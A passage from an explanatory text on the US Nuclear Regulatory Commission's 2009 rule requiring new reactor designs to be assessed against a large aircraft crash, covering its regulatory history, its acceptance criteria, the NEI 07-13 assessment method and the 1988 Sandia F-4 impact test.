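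The Commission rejected both proposals in April 2007. On 5 April it turned down Jaczko's request for a fast rulemaking (*Staff Requirements*, Bates, 2007). On 24 April it ended work on the staff's draft and told the staff to write a rule based on Klein's vote instead. Klein's proposal and reasons are attached to *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, April 2007).

Klein wanted the requirement in the licensing rules for new designs, so that designers would consider aircraft early. He gave the example of spacing out the openings where pipes and cables enter the containment, which is easy to do early and very hard to do later. He treated the crash as a beyond-design-basis event and modelled his approach on the 1985 severe accident policy, which he credited with making newly certified designs almost a hundred times safer. He opposed a fixed pass-fail test because the specified crash would be only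 one of an unlimited number of possible crashes.

Jaczko cast the only vote against the April decision, according to *Safety-design rules approved for nuke plants*, a press report on the announcement. He had accepted excluding aircraft from the design basis threat because the operating plants had emergency measures. He and Klein both wanted designers to consider a crash, but they disagreed over whether a design should have to survive it.

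The NRC published the proposed rule in October 2007 and received 32 comment letters. *Final Rule—Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (Borchardt and Cyr, 2008), the staff paper sent to the commissioners, reported that 31 commenters favoured requiring an assessment but none supported the rule exactly as proposed. The Commission approved the final rule on 17 February 2009. Its instructions, in *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2009), replaced the duty to limit damage "to the extent practical" with firm criteria, which brought the rule much closer to what Jaczko had asked for in 2006. Klein gave some of the credit to McGaffigan, saying that without his work "up to the week he died", the commissioners might never have agreed.

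### Why the two rules have different standing

Both rules apply to a new plant, but they do different jobs and have different legal standing:

| | Mitigation rule | Aircraft impact rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Operating and new plants | Applicants for new reactors |
| What they prepare for | Loss of large areas to fire or explosion, whatever the cause | The crash of a large commercial aircraft |
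| Main means | Procedures, trained people and available equipment | Features built into the design |
| Legal standing | Necessary for adequate protection | Safety enhancement |
| Whether cost matters | No, if the NRC finds the measure necessary | Yes |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reached this division by asking what a plant needs after a crash. It concluded that a crew could deal effectively with large fires and explosions by operational means, so it treated those measures as part of adequate protection and required them at every plant. Because it considered them sufficient, it classed additional protection through the design as an enhancement.

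The NRC can treat a stronger design as an optional improvement only if emergency measures are already good enough, as it judged them to be. The agency also called lower reliance on operators a "significant benefit" of the design rule, which suggests some doubt about how well a crew would perform. Emergency measures can be adequate and still leave room for improvement, but this doubt shows that critics should focus on whether they are adequate.

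The NRC also had practical reasons to keep aircraft impacts out of the design basis. Including them would have added the cost of stricter treatment. It would also have raised the awkward question of why operating plants had safety systems for pipe breaks but none for aircraft impacts, when both were design basis events.

To protect the rule's beyond-design-basis label, Borchardt and Cyr, the NRC's chief operating official and general counsel, advised the commissioners to avoid phrases such as "provide reasonable assurance" together with a design-basis standard. Such wording could have undermined the agency's earlier conclusions that emergency measures were sufficient and that aircraft did not belong in the design basis threat. Borchardt and Cyr suggested that the rule could require a realistic analysis of the expected result if the commissioners wanted firm criteria.

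### What followed from the choice

The NRC did not apply the aircraft impact rule to operating plants, although classing the rule as an enhancement left it free to do so. The agency had also classed the 1994 vehicle-bomb requirement as an enhancement, yet it required barriers at operating plants after weighing their costs and benefits. It could have done the same for aircraft if it had found a change worth its cost.

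The choice also made the new features cheaper. Equipment added solely for aircraft impacts does not have to meet the design-basis rules on design, construction, testing, operation and maintenance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that such features would still meet high quality standards but would be exempt from requirements such as redundancy. For example, a designer could add one extra pump far from the likely point of impact without adding a backup for it. A pump that already serves a design-basis event would still have to meet the stricter rules.

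This compromise seems sensible. Full safety-grade treatment might have led designers to add as little as possible, and a crash is already a severe test of the whole plant. The drawback is less certainty that the extra equipment will work in a crash, particularly since it may go unused for decades.

Designs that the NRC had already certified were harder to deal with. Certification is valuable because a company can order the design without reopening settled safety questions. Under 10 CFR 52.63, the agency may change a certified design only on limited grounds. One is that the change would increase safety substantially and enough to justify its direct and indirect costs.

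The October 2007 proposal left the four existing certifications alone. Klein expected their vendors to do the assessment anyway, because customers would want it. Many commenters were unconvinced, and the staff came to agree that the rule would miss its purpose if some future plants could avoid it by using an older design. The staff considered three solutions:

- A company applying to build a plant would do the assessment itself, without changing the certification.
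- The original vendors would have to amend all four designs soon after the rule took effect.
- Someone would have to amend a design before the NRC licensed a plant that used it, but designs without a buyer could wait.

The staff recommended making amendment a condition of the licence, mainly to keep plants of the same design alike. They found that the safety gain justified the cost. The decision immediately affected the South Texas Project, which had applied to build two reactors of an older certified design.

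The commissioners were more flexible and let an applicant address aircraft impacts in its own licence application. They told the staff to adjust section 52.63 and related provisions to allow this. This rare exemption from the NRC's own limits on changing approved designs meant that a buyer of an older design had to comply even if the vendor had done nothing to address aircraft impacts.

The NRC can also withdraw an enhancement more easily than a requirement it has found necessary for adequate protection. This helped the agency when it decided in 2026 to let the rule lapse.

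### The dispute over operating plants

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, and the New York attorney general's office commented on the 2007 proposal. The NRC's *Analysis of Public Comments on Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* includes them alongside local groups from areas near operating reactors. Some commenters wanted the rule to cover every operating plant and its spent fuel pools. Greenpeace, which adopted the Union of Concerned Scientists' comments as part of its own, objected that the proposal did not even cover all new reactors.

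The case for covering every plant is strong. In 2009, an attacker could choose among 104 operating reactors, none of them new. Electricity Forum's *NRC says new nuclear plants should be plane-proof* reported in 2007 that US utilities had not ordered a new plant in about 25 years. The rule therefore required less of the plants an attacker could reach than of plants that did not yet exist. As in the earlier two-site example, an attacker looking for the easier target could pick an older plant.

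Critics could also use the law of adequate protection against the agency. The NRC may not excuse a plant from a necessary measure on the grounds that it is expensive to retrofit. The agency argued that designers can separate pipes cheaply at the design stage, which is a reason to ask more of new plants but not evidence that existing plants do enough. The agency needed its studies of the existing fleet for that evidence, but its detailed site-specific studies covered only a limited number of plants. Outsiders could read a public summary but could not check the sensitive details. The emergency measures had to work with existing or readily available equipment, so what a plant had on hand limited what the NRC required of it.

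The NRC replied that operating plants were already safe enough. For the plants it had studied, it found a low likelihood that a crash would both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. This finding assumes a crash, so it does not depend on how likely an attack is. The agency added that plant crews would have time to act and that existing emergency plans would still work if radioactivity escaped. It also cited better aviation security, though that does not protect a plant once an aircraft has hit it.

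McGaffigan stated the legal part of the reply most bluntly. He said that requiring beamhenges would turn a duty to ensure adequate protection into a guarantee of perfect protection, and that groups that wanted such a guarantee should ask Congress to change the law. He added that they might then explain why it should apply to nuclear plants and not to cars, food, medicines or chemical works.

That is a fair answer to critics who demand absolute safety, but a more modest criticism is stronger. The NRC could have required the owner of each operating plant to analyse the same specified crash and make whatever changes proved practical, much as it had done for vehicle bombs in 1994. It did begin or plan more site-specific studies, which partly served this purpose, but it set no public standard that the owners' buildings had to meet. Whether this matters depends on how well the emergency measures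 would work at the weakest plant, and most of the evidence on that is secret.

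## Specifying the crash and the pass criteria

Paragraph (a) of the aircraft impact rule, 10 CFR 50.150, sets out what an applicant must show, which crash it must assume and which applicants must comply. Who must comply depends mostly on dates. The rule took effect on 13 July 2009 and applies to new permits, licences and certifications issued after then, even if the company applied earlier. It exempts plants that already had a construction permit, because the NRC did not think a beyond-design-basis event justified redesigning a half-built plant. Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee therefore did not have to comply, since it got its construction permit in 1973, although it did not get its operating licence until 2015.

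### The specified impact

Every applicant must assume that a large airliner hits the plant. The airliner must be a type used for long flights in the United States, carrying the usual amount of fuel for such a flight. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained that this means domestic flights. The assumed speed and angle of impact must reflect how well both experienced and inexperienced pilots could control a large aircraft flying as low as a nuclear plant.

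Pilot skill matters because a reactor building is much lower than a skyscraper, and an airliner is hard to control at high speed near the ground. The NRC interviewed pilots, studied flight simulations and consulted the aircraft industry and other governments to settle on a plausible impact angle, according to its *Analysis of Public Comments on Consideration of Aircraft Impacts*. Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group, complained that considering the angle at all gave too much "wiggle room". But the NRC chooses the angle, so a designer cannot pick a convenient one.

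The regulation contains no numbers. The NRC put the aircraft's weight, speed, impact angle and fuel load in a guidance document that it protects as safeguards information. The guidance also includes a loading function, a curve showing the force the crumpling aircraft exerts on a structure over time.

Public figures give a rough idea of how much these choices matter. One commenter wanted the rule to specify an aircraft of 395,000 pounds, about the maximum take-off weight of a Boeing 767, flying at 590 miles an hour with 10,000 gallons of fuel. The same commenter cited an engineering report on the aircraft that hit the Pentagon, which weighed 180,000 pounds and was flying at 530 miles an hour with roughly 5,000 gallons. Kinetic energy is

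$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} m v^2,$$

which gives about 6.2 billion joules for the proposed crash and 2.3 billion for the one at the Pentagon. The proposed crash has 2.7 times the energy and twice the fuel. Speed alone makes a large difference. The two aircraft that hit the World Trade Center were reportedly flying at 470 and 590 miles an hour, and at equal weight the faster one would have had 58 percent more energy. A wall that stops one of these crashes might not stop another, and nobody can tell from the regulation which of them is closest to the specified impact.

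### Secrecy

The NRC refused to publish the figures because terrorists could use them. The concern is reasonable, since anyone who knew the assumed weight and speed would know what to exceed. Designers and their contractors can see the guidance if they pass the NRC's checks and need it for their work.

Secrecy made the public consultation lopsided, though. Between June and December 2007, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff gave the figures to four reactor vendors: Westinghouse, GE-Hitachi, Mitsubishi and AREVA. The comment period ran from October to December, so some of them could see the specified impact before commenting on it, while everyone else had only a general description. Northern Lights Engineering, a small firm, objected that the NRC had described the aircraft "in only the most general terms". One commenter pointed out that government documents already contained the figures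 for the September 11 aircraft.

The NRC replied that its description was detailed enough for people to comment on, and that many had done so. It found only one comment suggesting that the missing details were a serious obstacle. The reply answers the legal question of whether people had a fair chance to comment, but it doesn't help an outside engineer judge how severe the specified impact is.

Because the figures are in guidance, which agency staff can usually revise without a new rulemaking, the staff might have made the requirement much stricter or weaker without changing the regulation. In February 2009 the commissioners had the staff add a footnote that lets only the Commission approve changes to the detailed figures. The instruction is in the memorandum by Vietti-Cook that also set the pass criteria. A vote by the commissioners is a better safeguard than a staff decision, though outsiders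 might still not learn what had changed.

### Why the crash stays the same

The NRC kept the specified impact separate from threat assessments, and it also declined to update the impact automatically as aircraft change. If it adopted a heavier aircraft when a design's certification came up for renewal, it would generally have to impose the change on every plant that uses the design, and owners might have to strengthen existing buildings. The NRC considered that cost unwarranted for a beyond-design-basis event. It also reasoned that the rule's purpose was met once designers had taken a crash into account.

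One commenter wanted designers to forecast the size, speed and angle of aircraft at the end of a plant's licence, perhaps in 2050, as they would for other transport hazards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called this "speculative and of questionable value". Other commenters wanted the NRC to re-examine the figures periodically. It declined, saying the rule was an enhancement beyond adequate protection.

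Designers need a stable target because late changes to a reactor are expensive, but attackers can adapt. If airlines put much heavier aircraft on domestic routes, a plant designed for the old figures would still comply with the rule, and so would a new design unless the Commission had revised those figures.

The NRC kept the power to reconsider the figures if "a change to the threat environment or other factors" warranted it. New threats can therefore change the specified impact only if the Commission decides they should. A weakness of the rule is that it sets no date for such a decision. The NRC could have reviewed the figures every ten years and applied any change only to designs it had not yet approved, so that the target stayed fixed for existing designs.

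### Objections to a single aircraft

Several commenters thought that one airliner was too narrow a test:

- New York's attorney general and Three Mile Island Alert wanted the rule to include smaller aircraft. They cited a General Electric study and a risk study of the Indian Point plant, both of which recognised that small aircraft can do significant damage. They also warned about radio-controlled aircraft carrying explosives.
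- Beyond Nuclear and Pilgrim Watch, two groups critical of nuclear power, wanted designers to consider several private aircraft loaded with fuel and explosives, arriving together or in succession. Private flights escape much of the screening that airlines apply, and many reactors are within ten miles of an airfield, which leaves little time to react.
- Northern Lights Engineering wanted the aircraft to be as large as a Boeing 747, because about sixty plants are on or near the coast, where intercontinental flights could reach them.

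The NRC rejected all three suggestions. It confirmed that designers need not consider an aircraft filled with explosives. It said it had based the specified impact on its own studies since 2001, which covered the types and numbers of commercial aircraft in US airspace, and on discussions with other agencies and foreign regulators. On the 747, it again pointed out that the rule went beyond adequate protection.

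These replies mostly restate the NRC's choice. A better defence is that a building able to stop a large airliner will also stop many smaller aircraft, and that any list of attacks has to leave some out. This defence is weaker for attacks with multiple aircraft. A designer can meet the rule by putting two sets of pumps on opposite sides of the plant, so that one crash cannot destroy both, but two crashes might. Hijackers took four airliners on September 11, so a coordinated attack was plausible.

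The New York attorney general and several groups also wanted designers to consider ways to prevent the impact, such as camouflage, smoke screens and the steel "beamhenges" that the NRC had already declined to require. Designers may add such features, but the rule does not require them to consider any, because it starts from the premise that the aircraft hits. The NRC doubted that the devices would work or be worth their cost. It also cited "the low likelihood of such events", even though the rule leaves likelihood out.

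### Four functions and two criteria

After the specified impact, the applicant must show that the plant meets two acceptance criteria. Let $C$ mean that the reactor core stays cooled, $K$ that the containment stays intact, $F$ that the spent fuel stays cooled and $P$ that the spent fuel pool stays intact. The design passes if

$$(C \lor K) \land (F \lor P),$$

where $\lor$ means "or" and $\land$ means "and". Each "or" allows both functions to survive but requires only one. For example:

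| Design | Core cooled | Containment intact | Spent fuel cooled | Pool intact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No | Pass |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | No | Fail |

Both designs keep two of the four functions. In design A, the core may melt, but the containment holds the radioactive material, and the spent fuel stays cool even though its pool is damaged. In design B, the core stays cool and the containment stays intact, but nothing protects the spent fuel. Nine of the sixteen possible combinations pass.

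The applicant has to consider how the crash affects all four functions but can rely on one for the reactor and one for the spent fuel. For the reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission prefers designers to show that the core stays cooled, though they may show instead that the containment stays intact. For the spent fuel, it prefers them to show that the pool stays intact. In their October 2008 draft, the staff had preferred cooling for the spent fuel as well. The final preference seems better, because a pool that still holds its water gives the crew time to restore cooling.

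An applicant meets the criteria through "design features", such as walls, separated equipment and diverse power supplies, and "functional capabilities", such as the flow of a pump or the load that a wall can carry. If the existing design already passes, the applicant only has to describe the relevant features and capabilities and explain how they meet the criteria, so complying with the rule does not necessarily make a plant stronger. The NRC said that a design that already passed would show that the designer had been "forward-thinking".

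### How the NRC arrived at the criteria

The NRC's 2007 proposal had no firm pass criteria. Applicants would have described how their designs "avoid or mitigate, to the extent practicable" the effects of the crash. They would have had to address core cooling, containment integrity and spent fuel pool integrity, but a design could have fallen short on all three if no improvement was practicable.

One commenter argued that this imposed no real requirement, because an applicant could list features it already had and state that they helped. The Union of Concerned Scientists worried that a designer could reject a large security improvement because of a tiny safety drawback. The industry liked the flexibility. Its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), said the phrase let designers weigh competing aims, and it wanted the NRC to confirm that they could consider cost.

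The NRC had asked whether to add a limit on the radiation dose to the public, using the siting guidelines in 10 CFR Part 100. NEI, AREVA and the law firm Morgan Lewis opposed this. NEI and Morgan Lewis pointed out that the NRC uses those limits to judge designs against design-basis events, so applying them to the crash would imply that the crash was also a design-basis event. NEI instead proposed the two functional criteria now in the rule.

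A dose limit would have measured what people near a plant care about most, but applicants would have had to estimate how much radioactive material escapes and where the wind carries it, as well as the damage. Functional criteria let applicants skip those extra estimates, but they give the same pass to a plant that survives almost untouched and one that ends up with a melted core inside its containment. They also cover only the reactor and the spent fuel in its pool. New York's homeland security office wanted the assessment to include dry casks, in which plants store older spent fuel outdoors, but the NRC left them to its separate storage rules.

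The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff agreed to drop the dose limit but accepted NEI's idea only in part. In their October 2008 draft, they wrote that they did not regard the functions as "hard and fast acceptance criteria". A designer with no practical way to keep the core cooled would have had to look for a practical way to keep the containment intact. If neither was practical, the design could apparently still comply. The staff took this approach to keep the rule clearly separate from the requirements for adequate protection.

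The commissioners went further than their staff by deleting the practicality test, dictating the wording of the two criteria and making them compulsory. An applicant can therefore no longer pass by arguing that every effective change would be too expensive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained that firm criteria provide "regulatory stability and predictability", which a practicality test could not. NEI had proposed the criteria to avoid a dose limit, but it had also supported the practicality test.

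### The "or" in each criterion

The "or" also came from the industry. Morgan Lewis and NEI argued that a cooled core releases little radioactivity even if the containment is broken, and that an intact containment can hold the release even if the core melts, because existing rules already require designers to assume such an accident when they assess a containment. They added that Chairman Klein had asked only for features to prevent a "simultaneous loss" of cooling and containment. They argued likewise that spent fuel is safe in a leaking pool as long as something keeps it cool. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted this reasoning in full.

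The proposed rule did not contain the "or", so critics had no reason to object to it in their comments. The obvious objection is that defence in depth relies on more than one barrier, and a plant can pass this test with only one left. A containment that survives the impact may have to withstand heat, steam and hydrogen from a melting core, possibly with some of its cooling equipment destroyed. The containment held at Three Mile Island. The earthquake and tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011 left the containments standing, but they leaked after the cores melted.

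The industry's argument therefore depends on how long the containment must stay intact, which the rule does not specify. If the containment only has to stop the aircraft from breaking through, this route is much weaker than keeping the core cooled. If it must also stay intact for the following hours and days, accepting one barrier seems reasonable for such an extreme event. The NRC's preference for core cooling suggests that it did not consider the two equally good, but it did not make that preference binding.

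### What counts as realistic

Applicants must use "realistic analyses" to show that they meet the criteria. The proposal had mentioned realistic assumptions only in its preamble, and the industry successfully lobbied to have them in the regulation itself. For a design-basis event, an analyst makes pessimistic assumptions, for example that concrete has only the minimum strength in its specification. A realistic analysis can use the concrete's expected strength.

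A wall can pass the assessment and still have a substantial chance of failing in the crash. Suppose an analyst's best estimate is that a wall can take 5 percent more force than the crash delivers, and that the uncertainty in this margin has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the wall has about a 37 percent chance of failing. A margin of 30 percent would reduce that to about 2 percent, but the rule does not require the larger margin. Designers may use conservative assumptions to allow for uncertainty or to save money, since a simple pessimistic calculation can be cheaper than a detailed one, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cannot require them.

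The NRC also cannot reject an analysis just because a more accurate one is possible. Engineers can always divide a computer model of a wall into smaller pieces or model the aircraft's engines in more detail, so a reviewer who insisted on the best possible analysis could keep an applicant working forever. Reviewers instead check that the analysis fits known data and physics and uses methods that professionals accept.

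The protection is broad, however. If two accepted methods give different answers and the more accurate one predicts that the wall fails, an applicant could use the less accurate one, and a reviewer could not object to its accuracy alone. The reviewer would have to show that the method conflicted with the data or fell outside accepted practice. The NRC limited such choices by planning to endorse a standard industry method, and it agreed with commenters that applicants should check their computer codes against impact tests.

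### Reduced use of operator actions

A design must meet the criteria "with reduced use of operator actions". Operator actions include anything operators do in the control room or at other control panels to run the reactor and the plant. "Reduced" means compared with the plants operating in 2009, where the emergency measures ordered in 2002 relied partly on people, for example to realign pumps and valves after the loss of a large area of the plant.

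The NRC required designers to reduce operators' work, but not to eliminate or minimise it. It recognised that automating everything could cause other problems, and it did not want a feature that helped in a crash but made some other accident worse. It judges the reduction across the whole set of features, so some can still depend on operators. It also dropped the word "strategies" from the proposed text, because a strategy usually involves people and the rule is about design.

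Designers still have to think about the people who would respond to a crash. If it could start a fire in a particular area, the designer should consider putting a water outlet and hose nearby, or fitting a wider pipe to deliver more water. The NRC did not want a missing or badly placed wall, water outlet or control panel to prevent a plant's crew from responding effectively.

"Reduced" is probably the loosest word in the rule, because the NRC didn't specify how much reduction it requires. Under the NRC's explanation, a design fails this requirement only if its features, taken together, don't reduce the use of operator actions at all. An applicant may not rely solely on operators, but a design that spares them a single difficult task might pass. In practice, a designer who uses thick walls and separated equipment will usually go well beyond that.

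### Reactors of other types

The four functions suit light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant and make up the whole US commercial fleet. Some newer designs use gas, liquid metal or molten salt instead. Morgan Lewis pointed out that such a plant might have a "reactor building" in place of a conventional containment, or keep spent fuel in storage tanks rather than a pool. It wanted the text to state that each requirement applied only where it fitted the design.

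The NRC agreed that some of the wording might not fit these reactors but declined to change it, because the suggested language did not specify which requirements would apply instead. It decided to review each design individually, waive criteria that made no sense for it, and add others where necessary. It could have excluded these reactors from the rule, but it feared that people would conclude the reactors did not need to withstand a crash.

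Keeping reactors that don't use water as a coolant under the rule was sensible, since a different coolant does not make a reactor less attractive to an attacker. But their developers did not get the predictability that the NRC had given as its reason for adopting firm criteria. A company designing a molten-salt reactor, in which the fuel may be dissolved in the coolant, could not tell from the rule what it would have to show instead of a cooled core and an intact pool.

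## Carrying out the assessment

The nuclear industry wrote a common procedure so that every designer would assess the crash the same way. The public version is the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Methodology for Performing Aircraft Impact Assessments for New Plant Designs* (2011), known as NEI 07-13. It draws on a 2003 study of existing plants by the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organisation. The NRC (2011) endorsed NEI 07-13 in Regulatory Guide 1.217. Applicants may use other methods, but the NRC (2020) tells its inspectors to evaluate any departure from this one. Tan (2023), reviewing practice for a British engineering conference, found few codes or standards for aircraft impact and listed NEI 07-13 among the most useful.

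The public version contains the equations and the damage rules but omits the protected numbers, such as the force of the crash over time, the properties of the engines, the steepest angle of descent and several distances in the damage rules.

### Finding what the aircraft could reach

For each way of cooling the core or the spent fuel, the analyst lists the pumps, tanks, valves, controls and power supplies it needs, then every building that contains any of them. A building is included even if only a pipe or cable passes through it, because a pump in an undamaged building cannot run if its power cable has burned in another. Buildings that contain none of these items need no further analysis.

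The analyst then goes through the remaining buildings wall by wall and floor by floor, asking whether an aircraft could hit each part. A strong building next door may shield a wall completely. A structure further away may shield only the lower part, since a descending aircraft could clear the top of it and still hit the wall higher up. The height it protects is

$$h = H - \frac{D \times G}{100},$$

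where $H$ is the height of the structure in the way, $D$ is its distance from the wall and $G$ is the number of feet the aircraft descends for every 100 feet it travels forward. The NRC protects the real value of $G$. With an invented value of 10, a structure 100 feet high and 500 feet away would protect the lowest 50 feet of the wall.

A vendor seeking certification of a standard design can count only structures whose positions the design fixes, so a cooling tower that a future owner might build elsewhere does not qualify.

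The analyst does detailed structural calculations for the containment and the spent fuel pool, because their walls hold the radioactive material or the water. Modelling every possible strike on the other buildings would take far too long, so the analyst mostly uses simplified rules derived from a limited number of detailed studies.

### Whether the wall holds

An aircraft's engine is compact and heavy enough to punch a hole in a wall, and the aircraft as a whole can push hard enough to make the wall collapse. Analysts calculate these effects separately because punching depends mostly on the engine and the thickness of the concrete, while collapse depends on how the whole structure bends and carries load.

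To estimate the damage from an engine, analysts use formulas that earlier researchers fitted to tests with solid cylinders. Because an engine crumples on impact, it does less damage than a solid cylinder of the same size and weight, and analysts adjust for this with correction factors from full-scale engine tests. For example, the Nuclear Energy Institute recommends halving the calculated penetration depth. Analysts also check for scabbing, in which the impact throws concrete off the back of the wall. The pieces were mostly small and slow in tests, so scabbing matters mainly when vital equipment is right behind the wall, and a steel liner prevents it.

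If the engine gets through, the analyst needs to know how fast it comes out. An energy balance gives

$$v_r = \sqrt{\frac{v^2 - v_p^2}{1 + m_c/m}},$$

where $v_r$ is the exit speed, $v$ is the impact speed, $v_p$ is the lowest speed at which the missile gets through, $m$ is its mass and $m_c$ is the mass of concrete it pushes out. Suppose that $v_p$ is 100 metres per second, the missile hits at 110, and the two masses are equal. The missile then comes out at about 32 metres per second. It was only 10 percent above the threshold but keeps nearly 30 percent of its speed. A small error in the threshold can therefore be the difference between a damaged wall and a heavy object flying across the next room. Measured exit speeds also vary most near the threshold, which is where a designer who has made the wall just thick enough will be.

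For the collapse of the whole wall, the analyst needs the force of the crash at each instant. The standard formula comes from the engineer Jorge Riera:

$$F(t) = P_c(x) + \alpha\,\mu(x)\,v(t)^2.$$

$F(t)$ is the force on the wall at time $t$, and $x$ is the length of aircraft that has crumpled by then. $P_c(x)$ is the force needed to crush the aircraft at that point along its length, $\mu(x)$ is its mass per unit length there, and $v(t)$ is the speed of the part that is still intact. The coefficient $\alpha$ comes from experiment, and NEI 07-13 gives it as 0.9.

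The first term is the resistance of the aircraft's structure as it crumples. The second is the force needed to stop the material reaching the wall at each instant. This second term contains the square of the speed because a faster aircraft delivers more mass per second and each kilogram has more momentum.

Take an imaginary aircraft, with round numbers chosen only to show the arithmetic. It is 20 metres long, has a mass of 1,000 kilograms per metre, hits at 200 metres per second and takes a force of 4 million newtons (4 MN) to crush. At first contact,

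$$F = 4\ \text{MN} + 0.9 \times 1{,}000 \times 200^2\ \text{N} = 4\ \text{MN} + 36\ \text{MN} = 40\ \text{MN},$$

which is about the weight of 4,000 tonnes. At half the speed, the second term falls to 9 MN and the total to 13 MN. The crushing force also slows the rest of the aircraft, but not by much. When half its length has crumpled, the other half is still moving at about 186 metres per second, and the force is still about 35 MN. A real aircraft has its mass concentrated in places such as the engines and the fuel tanks, so its force curve has peaks.

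The analyst applies the curve to a computer model that divides the building into many small elements and calculates how each one bends, cracks or crushes. Riera's formula can overstate the damage because it treats the wall as rigid, while a real wall gives way a little, which reduces the force of the impact. Designers may instead model the aircraft and the wall together. They must first show that their model aircraft reproduces the NRC's force curve when it hits a rigid wall.

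A realistic analysis can assume much stronger concrete than a design-basis one. In an example from the Nuclear Energy Institute, a designer specifies concrete with a strength of 4,000 pounds per square inch (psi). Builders aim above that, so the average strength is 4,619 psi. The analyst adds 20 percent because concrete gets stronger with age, then another 25 percent because it resists sudden loads better than slow ones. The result is 6,928 psi, 73 percent above the specified strength. For concrete at least 3 feet thick, the allowance for ageing is 40 percent, and the same steps give about 8,080 psi, twice the specified strength.

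Tests support each of these increases. Together they use up most of the reserve that a design-basis analysis would have kept, and the limits that define structural failure add no margin. Some of those limits are cautious for another reason. A sample of reinforcing steel may stretch by about 20 percent before it breaks, but analysts count a bar embedded in concrete as failed at 5 percent, because cracks in the concrete concentrate the stretching in short lengths of the bar.

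NEI 07-13 also fills a gap in the rule, which does not state how long a containment must stay intact. The aircraft must not perforate the containment, and the pressure from a damaged core must stay below the containment's ultimate capacity until the crew can start effective cooling. That cooling must then keep the pressure and temperature within limits indefinitely. If the impact has weakened the structure, the analyst must recalculate its capacity. These requirements are far more demanding than stopping the aircraft at the wall, and they answer much of the objection to letting a design pass with a melted core. However, they make the result depend partly on the crew, a dependence the rule was meant to reduce. The test for the pool is simpler. Its wall may crack, but the water must not leak below the minimum operating level.

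### From a broken wall to lost equipment

Where an aircraft could break into a building, the analyst draws a "damage footprint" on the floor plans and assumes everything inside the footprint has failed. The footprint combines three kinds of damage.

- Debris follows a path of set width into the building until enough reinforced concrete walls have stopped it. All active equipment and cables in the path fail immediately, and pipes break and may flood the area.
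- Shock travels through walls and floors and can disable equipment that the debris never reaches. It shakes the building at much higher frequencies than an earthquake does, so earthquake-proof equipment may still fail. The analyst sorts equipment into six classes, from relays and control panels, with a typical limit of 27 times the acceleration of gravity, to valves and filters, with a limit of 200 times. The more fragile the class, the further from the impact it is assumed to fail.
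- Fire spreads furthest. Burning fuel spray can raise the pressure inside by up to 5 psi, about a third of an atmosphere, which buckles ordinary fire doors. The fire then burns for several hours. Electrical equipment and cables that only the fire reaches are assumed to work for another five minutes.

The analyst repeats this for different points of impact and checks each time whether enough equipment survives. Suppose a plant has two pumps, either of which can cool the core. Pump A is in the path of the debris and stops at once. Pump B is in another building, but its power cable runs through a room that the fire reaches, so it stops after five minutes and the core loses its cooling. If the designer reroutes that cable, pump B keeps running and the design passes for that point of impact. Studies of existing plants found that rerouting a few important cables could be enough, and it is much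 cheaper than building a thicker wall.

### Where judgement enters

The fire rules are the part of the assessment that most clearly relies on judgement. The analyst assumes the fire spreads until it reaches either one three-hour fire barrier that can withstand 5 psi or two three-hour barriers that cannot. In the second case, the space behind the first barrier must be at least 2,000 cubic feet so that the pressure can dissipate. These conventions are reasonable, but a real fire would not spread exactly this way. In a very large room, for example, the pressure might never reach 5 psi, and the rule would then overstate the damage.

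The rules err in the other direction on false signals. Two wires in a burning cable can touch and send a command, such as an order to open a valve that should stay shut, which can be worse than the cable going dead. The Nuclear Energy Institute considers these faults too complex and unpredictable to include in an assessment of this kind. It relies instead on the separation between sets of safety equipment, each plant's ordinary fire analysis, and the emergency measures under the mitigation rule. This is practical, but it means the footprint shows only the equipment that stops working and omits equipment that acts on a false command.

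Some values come from expert judgment. Nobody can predict how each pipe in the debris path will break, since one may be crushed without leaking and another cut in two. To estimate flooding, an expert panel settled on an opening half the diameter of the pipe. Any single value would be wrong for most pipes, but using the same one for every design at least makes the results comparable.

The analyst then has to decide how much surviving equipment is enough. The procedure uses the success criteria from the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, which are based on expected performance. If the safety analysis requires two pumps but one would do under normal conditions, one is enough here. Equipment without a safety-related classification also counts if it survives and has power and cooling. A design may therefore pass because of equipment that its owner tests and maintains to a lower standard.

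Analysts normally assume that operators have had some warning and have shut the reactor down before the impact. If the crash could damage the shutdown equipment, they must also consider an impact without warning. After the impact, nobody can enter the burning areas for several hours, so a design cannot depend on someone turning a valve there. But the procedure does not specify how many actions elsewhere are acceptable, so the rule's requirement of "reduced" operator action remains vague.

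The Nuclear Energy Institute argues that cautious assumptions elsewhere offset these uncertainties. The assessment assumes that every aircraft hits flat walls at a right angle and in the middle of the panel, where it does the most damage, even if it could only have arrived at a slant. It also assumes that large machines do nothing to slow the debris. The argument is plausible for the structural calculations, because a head-on hit loads the wall more than most crashes would. It is weaker for the fire and equipment rules, because once the aircraft is inside, the angle at which it hit is a poor guide to whether a fire door holds or a spare pump starts.

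### The 1988 aircraft test

Before 1988, researchers had no full-scale measurement to check Riera's formula against. On 19 April that year, Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico drove an F-4 Phantom fighter into a block of concrete, with funding from a Japanese engineering institute. Rockets pushed the aircraft along a track to 215 metres per second, about 480 miles an hour (von Riesemann, Parrish and colleagues, *Full-Scale Aircraft Impact Test for Evaluation of Impact Forces Part 1*, 1989). It weighed 19 tonnes, including 4.8 tonnes of water in place of fuel.

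The block was 7 metres square and 3.66 metres thick, and weighed 469 tonnes with its platform. It floated on air bearings that kept friction very low, so the force of the impact could be calculated from the block's acceleration. By Newton's second law, each $g$ of acceleration (9.8 metres per second squared) meant a force of about 4.6 MN. Most of the force arrived between 20 and 60 milliseconds after first contact.

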